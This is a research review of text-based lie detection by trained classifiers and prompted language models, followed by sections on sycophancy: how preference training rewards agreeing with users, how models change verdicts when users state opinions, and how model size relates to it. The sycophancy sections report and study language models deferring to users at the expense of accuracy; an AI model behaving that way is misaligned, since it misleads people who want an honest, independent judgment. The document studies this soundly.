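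Training on more varied reviews can help classifiers detect deception across types of product. In *Online Deception Detection Refueled by Real World Data Collection* (2017), classifiers worked well across product types when they used general features of style, such as sentence complexity and language typical of advertising. Adding 1,232 deceptive reviews from other fields to the training data improved performance by 10–14% for health products, electronics and films. All of the texts were reviews, so the result doesn't show that the same classifier could judge an alibi.

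Shahriar, Mukherjee and Gnawali (2021) make the boldest claim of generality in *A Domain-Independent Holistic Approach to Deception Detection*. They report 93.4% accuracy across fake news, Twitter rumours and spam email, and suggest that there may be a universal pattern of deception. But they use "deception" more loosely than "lying". Someone who repeats a rumour may believe it, and spam differs from ordinary email in purpose and subject as well as honesty.

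Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, argue that classifiers have mostly learned the peculiarities of particular datasets. They built DeFaBel, three collections of German and English arguments in which participants tried to persuade a reader of a claim. Whether an argument counts as deceptive depends only on whether its writer believes the claim. In one pair of texts, two people argue that camels store water in their humps, but only the one who doesn't believe it is deceptive. Other participants correctly wrote that the humps store fat but were deceptive because they didn't believe it, so a classifier cannot succeed here by checking facts.

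In the newer DeFaBel collections, none of the linguistic cues the researchers measured correlated with deception to a statistically significant degree. Some cues did in four older English datasets, but they varied from one dataset to another. A LIWC measure of "authentic" language correlated with honesty when people gave opinions, but with deception when they described their plans for the week. Classifiers trained and tested on opinions about subjects such as abortion and euthanasia had F1 scores of about 0.7 to 0.8, even on topics absent from their training. On the DeFaBel collections, scores were close to 0.5, the level of random guessing, and they fell below that level on new topics in the first collection.

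This is a hard test because both honest and deceptive participants were following an instruction to persuade, on matters of little personal importance to them. A suspect inventing an alibi has more to lose and more details to keep straight, so the lie might be easier to detect from the wording. The study makes it much less likely that a universal set of verbal cues to lying exists, but it doesn't show that written lies are undetectable everywhere.

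### Is there a ceiling?

Loconte and colleagues argue that lie-detection accuracy has reached a ceiling of 70–75%. Meta-analyses put the accuracy of hand-coded methods, such as Criterion-Based Content Analysis, at about 70%. Interviews designed to make lying more mentally demanding are about 71% accurate. Because these methods are so different yet nearly as accurate as the classifiers, Loconte and colleagues infer that all of them share a limit, which they think current research practices are unlikely to raise.

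A limit on accuracy is plausible because the cues to lying are weak predictors. But the agreement between these averages is poor evidence that the limit is 70–75%, since individual classifiers can score above the average and the classifiers were used on different material. Fake reviews were the subject of 42% of the reports, and email and text-message spam the subject of another 8%. We can learn little from either about how well classifiers would judge witness statements.

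The figures for hand-coded methods may also be too high. Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019), in *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection*, found that 81% of recent psychological and legal studies that reported accuracy had measured it on the same data they used to find the best separation of lies and truths. Their simulations show that this can make a useless method look valid in small samples. Only 0.47% of the classifiers in the meta-analysis had this flaw. If better testing lowered the hand-coded figures, the convergence would weaken or disappear.

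Differences in origin between true and false statements raise the classifiers' average accuracy of 74.4%, and mislabelled statements can lower it. Loconte and colleagues could not test for publication bias, though they included preprints and counted every model in a report, not just the best one. The best-controlled comparison here, between honest and fake reviews by phone owners, gave 60–70% accuracy. The meta-analysis predicts 62.0% for offline experiments, with a wide interval of 45.4% to 75.6%. These results suggest that wording alone may reveal less than the average implies, although offline datasets are often too small for a classifier to learn much from.

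The main literature search ended in March 2025, and a second search in January 2026 covered the rest of 2025 in every database except the ACM Digital Library, a major source of computing research. The ceiling therefore applies to methods published by the end of 2025, few of which used large language models trained specifically to detect lies. It doesn't show what newer models could do with better data.

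### Comparison with people

Loconte and colleagues argue that even at this level of accuracy, classifiers are the best available way to detect lies from words. The classifiers' average of 74.4% is about 20 percentage points above the human average of 54%. Hand-coding can match it but requires trained raters and a lot of time. A program can process thousands of statements, and researchers can retrain it as new examples arrive.

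The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, since most were trained on examples from the same dataset and the people had no training. Yet the 60–70% that Soldner and colleagues found for honesty alone is still better than people's 54%, so the classifiers' advantage probably doesn't depend entirely on flawed data. It does depend on the setting, since classifiers were near chance on the DeFaBel arguments and had no clear advantage there over an untrained person.

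Beating unaided people is also a low standard and doesn't by itself justify acting on a classifier's output. Loconte and colleagues suggest a more limited use that may be practical sooner, in which a program could count theoretically meaningful cues in a statement. This would save raters time and make the program's reasoning easier to inspect.

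## Language models asked whether a person is lying

Since 2024, researchers have prompted language models to judge the honesty of hotel reviews, courtroom testimony, interviews about cheating and descriptions of friends. The models have usually been right between 50% and 60% of the time, about as often as people, with higher scores mainly on hotel reviews and testimony. Their bias toward judging statements true or false has varied much more than their accuracy. Depending on the topic, prompt and model, they have called from about a fifth to nearly all of the statements true.

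### The first tests

*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) compared people with three early systems: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. People were right 50–53% of the time and judged 59–64% of the statements true. The models were about as accurate but judged 67–99% of the statements true.

*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reports earlier results that differed greatly by prompt. After a neutral question, the models called 99.4% of the statements true and caught 1% of the lies. Warning them that a text might be deceptive changed little. When the prompt gave the actual proportion of lies, the models called 66.7% of the statements true and caught 44.7% of the lies, and overall accuracy rose from 51.4% to 61.3%.

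On a test with equal numbers of lies and truths, a judge that answers "true" 99% of the time can be correct at most about 51% of the time, however well it can tell them apart. The early models' near-chance accuracy was therefore partly due to their bias toward answering "true". Much newer models have since replaced all three.

### Hotel reviews and reasoning models

Barkett and colleagues tested eight later models on 200 reviews from the extended hotel dataset, half of them honest and half fake. Each model judged every review under three prompts, which gave 4,800 verdicts. The first prompt asked neutrally whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, the second said that the text might be deceptive or truthful, and the third said that half of the descriptions were deceptive.

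Six of the models were paired by company. Each pair had one reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and one non-reasoning model. In the table, the first number is accuracy and the second is the share of reviews judged true, both in percent.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt mentioning deception | Prompt giving the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 67.0 / 57.5 | 74.5 / 49.5 | 67.0 / 56.5 |
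| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 54.5 / 94.5 | 55.0 / 93.0 | 62.0 / 85.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 69.5 / 66.5 | 59.5 / 29.0 | 63.0 / 39.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.5 / 79.5 | 58.5 / 65.5 | 55.5 / 55.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 52.5 / 92.5 | 61.0 / 69.0 | 56.5 / 74.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54.0 / 60.0 | 50.5 / 53.5 | 52.5 / 52.5 |

Across the three prompts, the reasoning models called an average of 59% of the reviews true, compared with 71% for the non-reasoning models. Barkett and colleagues suggest that working in steps interrupts a model's tendency to accept what it reads. But the models in a pair can also differ in size and training, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which were built on the same underlying model. In that pair, the reasoning model, R1, called more of the reviews true, 79% compared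 with V3's 55%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model outside the pairs, caught just 7% of the fakes with the neutral prompt.

With the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 could tell some fake reviews from real ones, but its threshold for calling a review deceptive was very high. It flagged only 11 of the 200 reviews, ten of which were fake. It missed the other 90 fakes, so its accuracy was 54.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the prompt said that half of the reviews were deceptive, it flagged 30, of which 27 were fake. Barkett and colleagues suspect that sycophancy explains why models like this one do so well on truths and so badly on lies.

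Lowering a model's truth bias doesn't always make it more accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 79.5% of the reviews true with the neutral prompt and 55.5% when given the base rate. Its accuracy also fell, from 62.5% to 55.5%, because many of the additional reviews it labeled false were true.

The best result, o3's 74.5%, equals the average for trained classifiers. But it comes from only 200 reviews, in a dataset where different groups of people wrote the fake and real reviews. The reviews have been public for years, so the models had probably seen them in training. Barkett and colleagues think this had too little effect to matter, but they did not measure it. All eight models are now out of date.

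### Interviews about cheating

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) used recordings of people instead of written reviews. In twelve studies, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, judged from video with sound, or from sound alone, whether speakers were lying. Some speakers denied cheating in a game, and others described their friends. The researchers varied the length of the recordings, the proportion of lies, the background information and the persona they asked the model to adopt, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate.

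Higley (2025) reports in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* that, in one study of short interrogations, the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. Its balanced accuracy was 52.7%, so its verdicts gave almost no information about who had cheated. If half the people were lying, the model would call about five in six people liars. For statements about friends, it instead judged 71.7% to be true, and its accuracy was 57.7%, the highest in the twelve studies.

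The worst results came from longer interviews, which people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. Cohen's *Can AI detect when a person is lying* reports that the model was about 42.7% accurate on interviews averaging just over two minutes. Its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the proportion of lies was realistic.

The arithmetic of base rates explains how a score can fall so low. For overall accuracy to be 15.9%, either truth accuracy or lie accuracy must have been that low or lower. With such a strong lie bias, it was almost certainly truth accuracy, which means that the model accused at least 84% of the honest people. Suppose that a judge accuses 90% of honest people and 70% of liars. The judge is right 40% of the time if half of the speakers are lying, but only 16% of the time if one in ten is:

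(10% × 0.9) + (70% × 0.1) = 16%

These rates are hypothetical, but they nearly reproduce both of the model's scores. In the second case, someone who believed every speaker would be right 90% of the time.

If half of the longer interviews contained lies, bias alone cannot explain the 42.7%, because it cannot push a score below 50%. In that case, the model must have labeled honest people as lying more often than it did liars. Something in how the honest people spoke or answered may have led to this, but the scores alone are not enough to identify it.

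In the preprint of the article, Markowitz and Levine describe a "guilt bias" when people deny wrongdoing. This bias would be particularly harmful in police or workplace investigations, where innocent people have to deny things. They report in their 2026 paper that personas made no meaningful difference to accuracy or bias. All twelve studies used a single model that Google has long since replaced, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

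### Text, audio and video

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of giving a model more information. The three datasets were: 121 video clips from real trials, 320 videos from Miami University in which people describe someone they like or dislike, and the 1,600 hotel reviews. The prompt told the model that it was an expert in detecting deception and asked for a one-word verdict. Some prompts also included up to ten labelled examples. The researchers also fine-tuned some models on labelled statements.

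The table gives accuracy on text for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and for Gemma 2, a much smaller model from Google.

| Model and method | Trial testimony | Statements about people | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 67.6% | 52.4% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o, random examples | 71.7% | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o, similar examples | 79.6% | 55.7% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 2, no examples | 67.8% | 52.4% | 49.3% |
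| Gemma 2, similar examples | 71.7% | 55.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 75.2% | 66.6% | 90.3% |

Examples helped most when they resembled the statement in question. For hotel reviews, this is partly because similar reviews tend to have the same label. Of the ten reviews most like a given fake, about seven were also fake, so the examples' labels were a clue to the answer. For the trial clips and the statements about people, only about half of the similar examples had the matching label.

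The trial scores are high, but defendants' testimony was labeled deceptive on the basis of a guilty verdict, which may have been wrong. The clips come from public trials, so a model's training data may also include the outcomes of some cases. With only 121 clips, the best score has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points.

Miah and colleagues checked whether the hotel data gave models an unfair advantage by also using Soldner and colleagues' phone reviews, in which phone owners wrote both the honest and the fake reviews. The accuracy of fine-tuned models fell from 90–92% on hotels to about 73% on phones, while GPT-4o without examples did slightly better on phones, at 64.2%, than on hotels. A model given no labelled reviews cannot learn from them how the two groups of hotel reviewers differ, so its lower score may better reflect what it can detect.

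Sound and video added little. Two models given only video were right 51–52% of the time on the trials and 50% of the time on the statements about people. The F1 score of one of them, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, shows that it gave the same answer for all 320 videos of statements about people. Adding a transcript raised the trial scores to about 64%, still below GPT-4o's score from the transcript alone. An audio model was right 67% of the time on the trials but 49% on the statements about people.

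The video models did poorly partly because they missed what the speakers were doing. LLaVA-NeXT-Video described one woman as sitting calmly with minimal hand gestures, though human annotators had recorded complex hand movements, raised eyebrows and repeated nods. These models process only a few frames of each video. The researchers also trained an older kind of neural network on the clips at ten frames a second. It reached 82% accuracy on the trials from video alone but only 54% on the statements about people, so the trial result may depend on features of those particular clips.

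Asking for reasons didn't help much either. Meta's small Llama 3.1 model and Gemma 2 did worse in five of six comparisons when they had to reason before giving a verdict than when they gave the verdict first and explained it afterwards. On the trials, reasoning first lowered their scores by eight to ten percentage points. Neither was a reasoning model of the kind Barkett and colleagues tested, so these results don't contradict theirs.

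The models' explanations show which cues they cited. Llama 3.1 called 16 statements about people deceptive, citing vagueness, but 11 of them were honest. One honest speaker complained that a former friend kept getting people into trouble, then mentioned "that whole reason" without saying what it was, which the model labeled evasive. It also called an honest speaker deceptive, citing too many superlatives in her praise of her best friend. Both are ordinary ways of talking about people. The model wrote its explanations after its verdicts, so the reasons it gave may not be what produced the verdicts.

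### Seven theories of deception

Models may do poorly because nobody has told them what to look for. Markowitz and Levine tested this in August 2026 by giving GPT-4o, Llama 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the principles of seven theories of deception, one theory at a time. In half of the runs, each model also received six passages from the theory's main publications, picked by a search program as the most relevant to the statement being judged. Where possible, the researchers had asked the theorists to choose the publications. Each model judged 700 statements under each theory, with and without the passages, for a total of 39,200 verdicts.

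Accuracy was nearly the same with the passages (54.5%) as without them (54.6%). The prompt stated the theory's principles in both cases, so this comparison shows only that reading more about a theory didn't help. The experiment didn't test prompts without a theory, so it cannot show whether including one improves accuracy.

Even 54.6% is lower than the 59% that someone would have scored by calling every statement true, because 416 of the 700 statements were true. Balanced accuracy, the average of the models' accuracy on truths and on lies, was about 53%. Ranking the theories by balanced accuracy also changes their order.

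| Theory in the prompt | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | 58.8% | 60% | 46.9% |
| Verifiability approach | 55.2% | 59% | 32.2% |
| Ekman's leakage approach | 53.2% | 52% | 55.7% |
| Four-factor theory | 53.2% | 52% | 58.3% |
| Truth-default theory | 57.9% | 51% | 88.1% |
| Information manipulation theory | 52.7% | 49% | 68.2% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | 50.9% | 49% | 58.9% |

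Truth-default theory has the second-highest accuracy, but only because it led the models to call nearly every statement true in a test where most were. Its balanced accuracy is close to chance. Two theories about what people say did somewhat better on that measure. The "details and complications" approach holds that honest accounts contain more detail and more of the complications that make a story less tidy. The verifiability approach predicts that honest people mention more things that can be checked. The leakage approach and four-factor theory rely heavily on behaviour and emotion, which a transcript mostly leaves out.

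Most of the advantage of the two content-based theories came from the hotel reviews. Without the extra passages, models using the details approach were right about 71% of the time on hotel reviews, but 52% on statements about friends and 56% on trial testimony. Models using Ekman's approach did better on the testimony, at 64%. People paid to review a hotel where they had never stayed would have fewer details to offer, so the details approach may have helped the models recognise ignorance of the hotel more than dishonesty.

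The models' bias depended heavily on what the statements were about, even when the theory stayed the same. With Ekman's approach and no extra passages, the four models together judged 83% of hotel reviews true, 66% of statements about friends, 40% of trial testimony and 25% of denials in one set of cheating interviews, although 94 of the 112 people in those interviews were telling the truth. The models seem to have reacted more to the situation of a person under suspicion denying wrongdoing than to differences between the speakers. Gemini 1.5 Flash had shown the same pattern a year earlier.

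On these cheating interviews, models with the extra passages were right 74% of the time using truth-default theory and 29% of the time using interpersonal deception theory. Nearly all of this difference comes from bias. The models judged most people honest with the first theory and most people to be lying with the second, and 84% of the people were honest. With truth-default theory, the models identified 85% of the honest people and 14% of the liars, a balanced accuracy of 50%. With interpersonal deception theory, they identified 21% of the honest people and 71% of the liars, a balanced accuracy of 46%.

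Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate and the most truth-biased of the four models. Most of the statements were true, so its truth bias may account for some of its lead. The experiment is also much smaller than it looks, because its 39,200 verdicts cover only 700 statements.

### The Miami University database

In *Lie detection and language models* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Philosophy bear reports accuracy of up to 94% on statements that other researchers' models could barely judge better than chance. The statements come from the Miami University database. Each of its 80 speakers chose one person they liked and one they disliked, then claimed once to like and once to dislike each of them, giving two honest statements and two false ones. People who watched videos of the statements were right 51.8% of the time.

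Philosophy bear obtained the 94% figure by training a classifier on a language model's activations, not by asking the model who was lying. Activations are the large sets of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text, and they represent what it has read. Philosophy bear took them from Ministral-3-8B, a small model that had learned only to continue text, and fitted logistic regressions to them. A logistic regression is a simple statistical formula that here estimates the chance that a statement is a lie.

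Accuracy depended on how much the program had to work with:

| What the program received | Correct |
|---|---|
| One statement at a time | 238 of 318 statements (74.8%) |
| Two statements by the same speaker, one true and one false, both claiming to like someone or both claiming to dislike someone | 139 of 159 pairs (87.4%) |
| The same pair, plus the speaker's other two statements with their true and false labels | 149 of 158 pairs (94.3%) |

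Only the first test resembles the experiments with prompted models, and 74.8% is a high score for this database. Philosophy bear used separate formulas for claims of liking and claims of disliking, and tested them on statements not used in training.

In the other tests, the program only had to choose which of two statements was more likely to be the lie. Comparing a speaker with themselves removes many irrelevant differences, such as how much detail the person normally gives. Each pair contains exactly one lie, so truth bias and lie bias are also impossible. Philosophy bear calls the 94.3% figure provisional because information about the correct answers may have leaked into the test.

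Philosophy bear argues that investigators can often find earlier statements by a suspect that they know to be true or false, or get the suspect to make some. This is a reasonable defence of using a speaker's own statements as a baseline. But an investigator who knows that one statement is true cannot assume that a second, unverified statement is a lie. Someone still has to decide how suspicious the second statement must look before they accuse the speaker, and that decision brings back the problem of bias.

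The program may have detected how people felt about someone rather than whether they were lying. People who falsely claim to like someone actually dislike them, and people who falsely claim to dislike someone may be fond of them. If some of that feeling shows in their words, a program can spot both lies without recognising anything that lies have in common. Philosophy bear found evidence for this explanation. The pattern in the activations that separated true from false claims of liking was unrelated, or even slightly opposite, to the one that separated true from false claims of disliking. A general sign of lying should have looked similar in both. The method may therefore reveal hidden feelings about other people, which Philosophy bear considers alarming enough, but there is little reason to expect it to detect a false alibi.

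Philosophy bear also prompted ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model at the time, to judge the pairs. It got 110 of 159 right, or 69.2%. The regression on activations from Ministral-3-8B, a far smaller model, got 87.4% on the same pairs. Activations can contain information that a model doesn't use when asked for a verdict.

The 69.2% is still higher than earlier prompted models scored on this database. GPT-4o scored 52.4% in the experiments by Miah and colleagues, and the four models in Markowitz and Levine's experiment scored between 50% and 54% with six of the seven theories. But those models judged single statements, which is harder than picking the lie from a pair. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a judge that picks the lie in 69% of pairs would be right about 64% of the time on single statements, provided it set its threshold for calling a statement a lie well.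 Part of the remaining improvement may come from comparing statements by the same speaker.

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol may therefore be a better judge than the older models, but 159 pairs on one subject are not much evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and most of the other results here come from even older models. A newer model might be better at telling lies from truths.

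## Sycophancy, model size and the direction of errors

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. It can make a verdict on a claim or a person depend on what the user seems to believe. Barkett and colleagues suspect that it causes the truth bias some models show when they judge hotel reviews. Stronger models might not solve the problem, because early studies found that larger models were more sycophantic.

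### How training rewards agreement

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. A second program, called a reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. The developer then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model scores those answers highly, and the language model learns to agree more.

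The best-known evidence that people prefer such answers comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the study examined five AI assistants for answers that matched users' views, gave way to users' statements about facts or copied users' mistakes. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) reports that, in a set of human preferences used for training, matching the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose.

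Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training amplifies such a preference. In their idealised version of RLHF:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ constant

Here β measures how strongly the training favours high rewards, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, and that before this training the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. If every agreeing answer earns one more unit of reward than every correction, the trained model agrees 54% of the time when β is 1, and 76% when β is 2. A model that agreed only 1% of the time at first would agree just 3% of the time when β is 1. Training on biased ratings therefore does the most damage where the model was already unsure.

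In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it agreed with them too much, even about obviously false claims (Jittham, 2026, *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*). OpenAI blamed training that gave too much weight to users' short-term preferences (cited by Shapira and colleagues).

Sycophancy can also spread without anyone preferring agreeable answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, a small open model. The researchers asked it factual questions, told it that its correct answers were wrong, and counted how often it abandoned them. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after a training stage that used pairs of better and worse answers, although the researchers found no open sycophancy in those pairs. In about half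 of them, the answer labelled better came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the one labelled worse came from Qwen3-0.6B, which is far less sycophantic. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, but when the researchers swapped the labels to favour the smaller model's answers, the rate was 0.6%. OLMo seems to have picked up the larger model's sycophancy while learning to match the quality of its ordinary answers. Developers therefore can't rely on deleting flattering examples to remove sycophancy.

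### A verdict that depends on who asks

Suppose one user asks a model, "Was Napoleon unusually short for his time?" Another writes, "I believe Napoleon was unusually short for his time. Am I right?" The second user has offered no evidence, so the model should answer no to both. A sycophantic model is more likely to say yes to the second user than to the first.

The same can happen with questions about honesty. A model may call an employee's account a lie when her manager writes "I think she's lying" and call the same account truthful when a colleague writes "I believe her." Sycophancy therefore adds truth bias for trusting users and lie bias for suspicious ones, which makes the model least useful to people who want an independent opinion.

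*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) tested seven small models on multiple-choice exam questions. When the user claimed to believe a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. A model guessing among four options would choose it 25% of the time. Whether users presented themselves as beginners or experts made little difference, but "I believe" had more effect than "they believe". Two of the models, OPT and Pythia, were never trained on human ratings, so such training can't be the only cause of sycophancy. Models may also simply tend to repeat whatever is in the prompt.

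Wang and colleagues then looked for the point where a model's answer changes. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give if it stopped at any of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, no answer was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. When the user gave no opinion, the correct answer then took the lead. When the user gave a wrong opinion, the user's answer began to rise at about layer 16 and became dominant at about layer 19. The model's overall internal activity in the two cases diverged later, most strongly around layer 23. Changing the activity at critical layers reduced sycophancy, which is evidence that those layers help cause it. With a wrong opinion in the prompt, the correct answer never took a strong lead, so the model does not seem to have reached the correct answer and then suppressed it in favour of the user's.

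A stated opinion also sways much stronger models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence attributing a plausible wrong answer to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or another source. The models followed the user more often than the friend, but they followed the more authoritative sources far more often than the user. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) likewise found that a cited authority influenced models more than the user's opinion did. It also found that models were more sycophantic on subjective questions than on objective ones.

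In another test, Shapira and colleagues told the models that only an independent grader would see their answers. The user's false belief shifted the answers about as much as when the user would see them. This is evidence against deliberate flattery, though a model that learned in training to agree with users could still do so when no user is watching. Shapira and colleagues think models treat the user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight.

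Making a model less sycophantic may also make it worse at accepting corrections. In a test where half of the suggested answers were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, those rates rose to 27% and 98%. A fact-checker built on Opus 5 would be harder to mislead than one built on Sonnet 5, but it might also ignore a good source. In two small open models, researchers found 1,000 weights (numbers adjusted during training) that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic but also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources.

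Models are also more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user sounds surer of a false one. De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open models and found that they did so 17% of the time when the user was very unsure and 47% of the time when the user was very sure. The rate was 55% when an expert supported the false answer. It stayed below 1% when users described themselves, for example as a professor, without favouring an answer.

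### What one score leaves out

Which models look most sycophantic depends on how the user disagrees. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven recent models whether the actions in short stories were wrong, then replied with a line of pushback. They measured how much more often each model changed its verdict than when they repeated the question without pushback. For GPT-5-mini, the increase was 38.1 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Across the ten models the researchers compared, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated.

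Pushback had a much larger effect on stories where a model's answers had varied between attempts. For the fairly confident opinion, the difference was about 40 percentage points. Judgments about honesty may therefore be especially vulnerable to pushback, because a short statement often gives the model little evidence either way.

Changing an answer under pressure can also improve it. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation after pushback, and usually reached the right answer when it did. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. A single rate of changed answers counts both behaviours as sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that an often-cited 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues found sycophancy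 in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but that a model changed from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%.

### Is truth bias a form of sycophancy?

Barkett and colleagues inferred "sycophantic tendencies" in o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 from the models' accuracy on honest hotel reviews and inaccuracy on fake ones. Any truth bias produces that pattern, whatever its cause. Their prompts didn't include a user opinion for the models to agree with. A model might still assume that the user hopes the review is honest, but it isn't obvious why someone who asks whether a reviewer is lying would hope so.

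There are at least two other explanations. Models may treat statements as true by default, perhaps because most of their training text was sincere. They may also favor certain responses, such as the word "yes" or the first option in a list.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's results count against a general tendency to say yes. It called 79.5% of the reviews true in Barkett and colleagues' neutral test, but accepted at most 22% of the claims about cause and effect in Chang's *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), although half were valid. Markowitz and Levine's models showed a similar reversal, with a truth bias for hotel reviews and a lie bias for denials of cheating. Sycophancy could still explain the lie bias if asking about a suspect hints at the user's suspicion and the models went along with the hint. But without an experiment that varies the user's opinion,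 this explanation can be made to fit almost any result.

Such an experiment could use statements whose truth the researchers know, half of them lies. Some prompts would give no opinion. Others would say that the user thinks the speaker is honest, or that the user thinks the speaker is lying, without regard to the truth. A further set would give the same opinions as those of a stranger. Researchers would also ask the question both ways, as "Is this true?" and "Is this a lie?", and vary the order of the options. The three explanations predict different results:

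| Explanation | User thinks the speaker is lying | A stranger thinks so instead | Question changes from "Is this true?" to "Is this a lie?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Far fewer statements judged true | Much smaller effect | Same verdicts |
| Default to belief | Fewer judged true, if the model treats the opinion as evidence | About the same effect | Same verdicts |
| Habit of saying "yes" | Little change | Little change | Truth bias becomes lie bias |

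More than one explanation may be right, in which case the experiment would show how much each contributes. Huang and Zhang use a simple score for the habit of saying yes in moral judgments. Adapted to honesty, it is:

yes bias = share of "yes" answers to "Is this true?" + share of "yes" answers to "Is this a lie?" − 1

A model that says yes to 80% of the first questions and 20% of the second scores 0, and its truth bias is real because it consistently judges 80% of statements true. If it says yes to 80% of both, it scores 0.6, and its apparent truth bias comes from a preference for "yes". In Huang and Zhang's models, the bias before any pushback was at most 0.066 in either direction, far too small to explain why GPT-4.1 called 94.5% of hotel reviews true, unless the bias is much stronger for questions about honesty. Under pushback, the answers often shifted towards "no", by as much as 0.264,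 so a test that asks the question only one way can give a misleading result.

Jittham came close to the needed experiment. Six models judged 200 hotel reviews, and after each verdict the user said it was wrong and gave the opposite one. The first verdict can show truth bias, and the change after the user's reply can show sycophancy. However, the user always contradicted the model, so the design doesn't show how an opinion stated at the start would affect the verdict. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. For o3, 18% of verdicts changed from right to wrong and 6.5% from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, but the reported drop is 7 points.

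For now, Barkett and colleagues' results are evidence of truth bias, not sycophancy. A default judgment that changes with the subject fits the existing results better than a general tendency to please users.

### When larger models do worse

Language models usually improve as they grow, but on some tasks larger models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. TruthfulQA, a 2022 test by Lin, Hilton and Evans, became a standard example. Its questions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, invite answers based on common misconceptions. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) explains that larger models sometimes gave more false answers because they had learned more thoroughly what people write, including their mistakes. Also in 2022, Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer.

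Chang notes that the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find more tasks on which larger models do worse, produced examples involving negation and counter-intuitive truths. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei and colleagues tested models trained with five times as much computing power as those in the contest. Only four of the eleven prize tasks still showed inverse scaling, and on six others performance fell and then rose again with size. RLHF can make a model agree with its user's mistakes, but it also made GPT-4 less likely to repeat popular misconceptions. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a large improvement over GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA that appeared only after RLHF.

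### Size and sycophancy in 2026

Recent studies disagree about whether larger models are more sycophantic. De Marez and colleagues found that among models trained to follow instructions, larger ones gave way to false suggestions less often. They explain this with a margin, which measures how strongly a model favours the truth before anyone puts pressure on it:

margin = ln(probability of the true answer ÷ probability of the false answer)

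Suppose one model gives the true answer a probability of 90% and another gives it 60%, with the rest going to the false answer. Their margins, in log-odds, are about 2.2 and 0.4. If the user's opinion lowers both margins by 2, the first model still gives the true answer a probability of 55%, while the second gives it only 17%. Larger instruction-trained models had bigger margins and were also somewhat less sensitive to pressure. In models without instruction training, margins also grew with size, but how often the models gave in to pressure barely changed.

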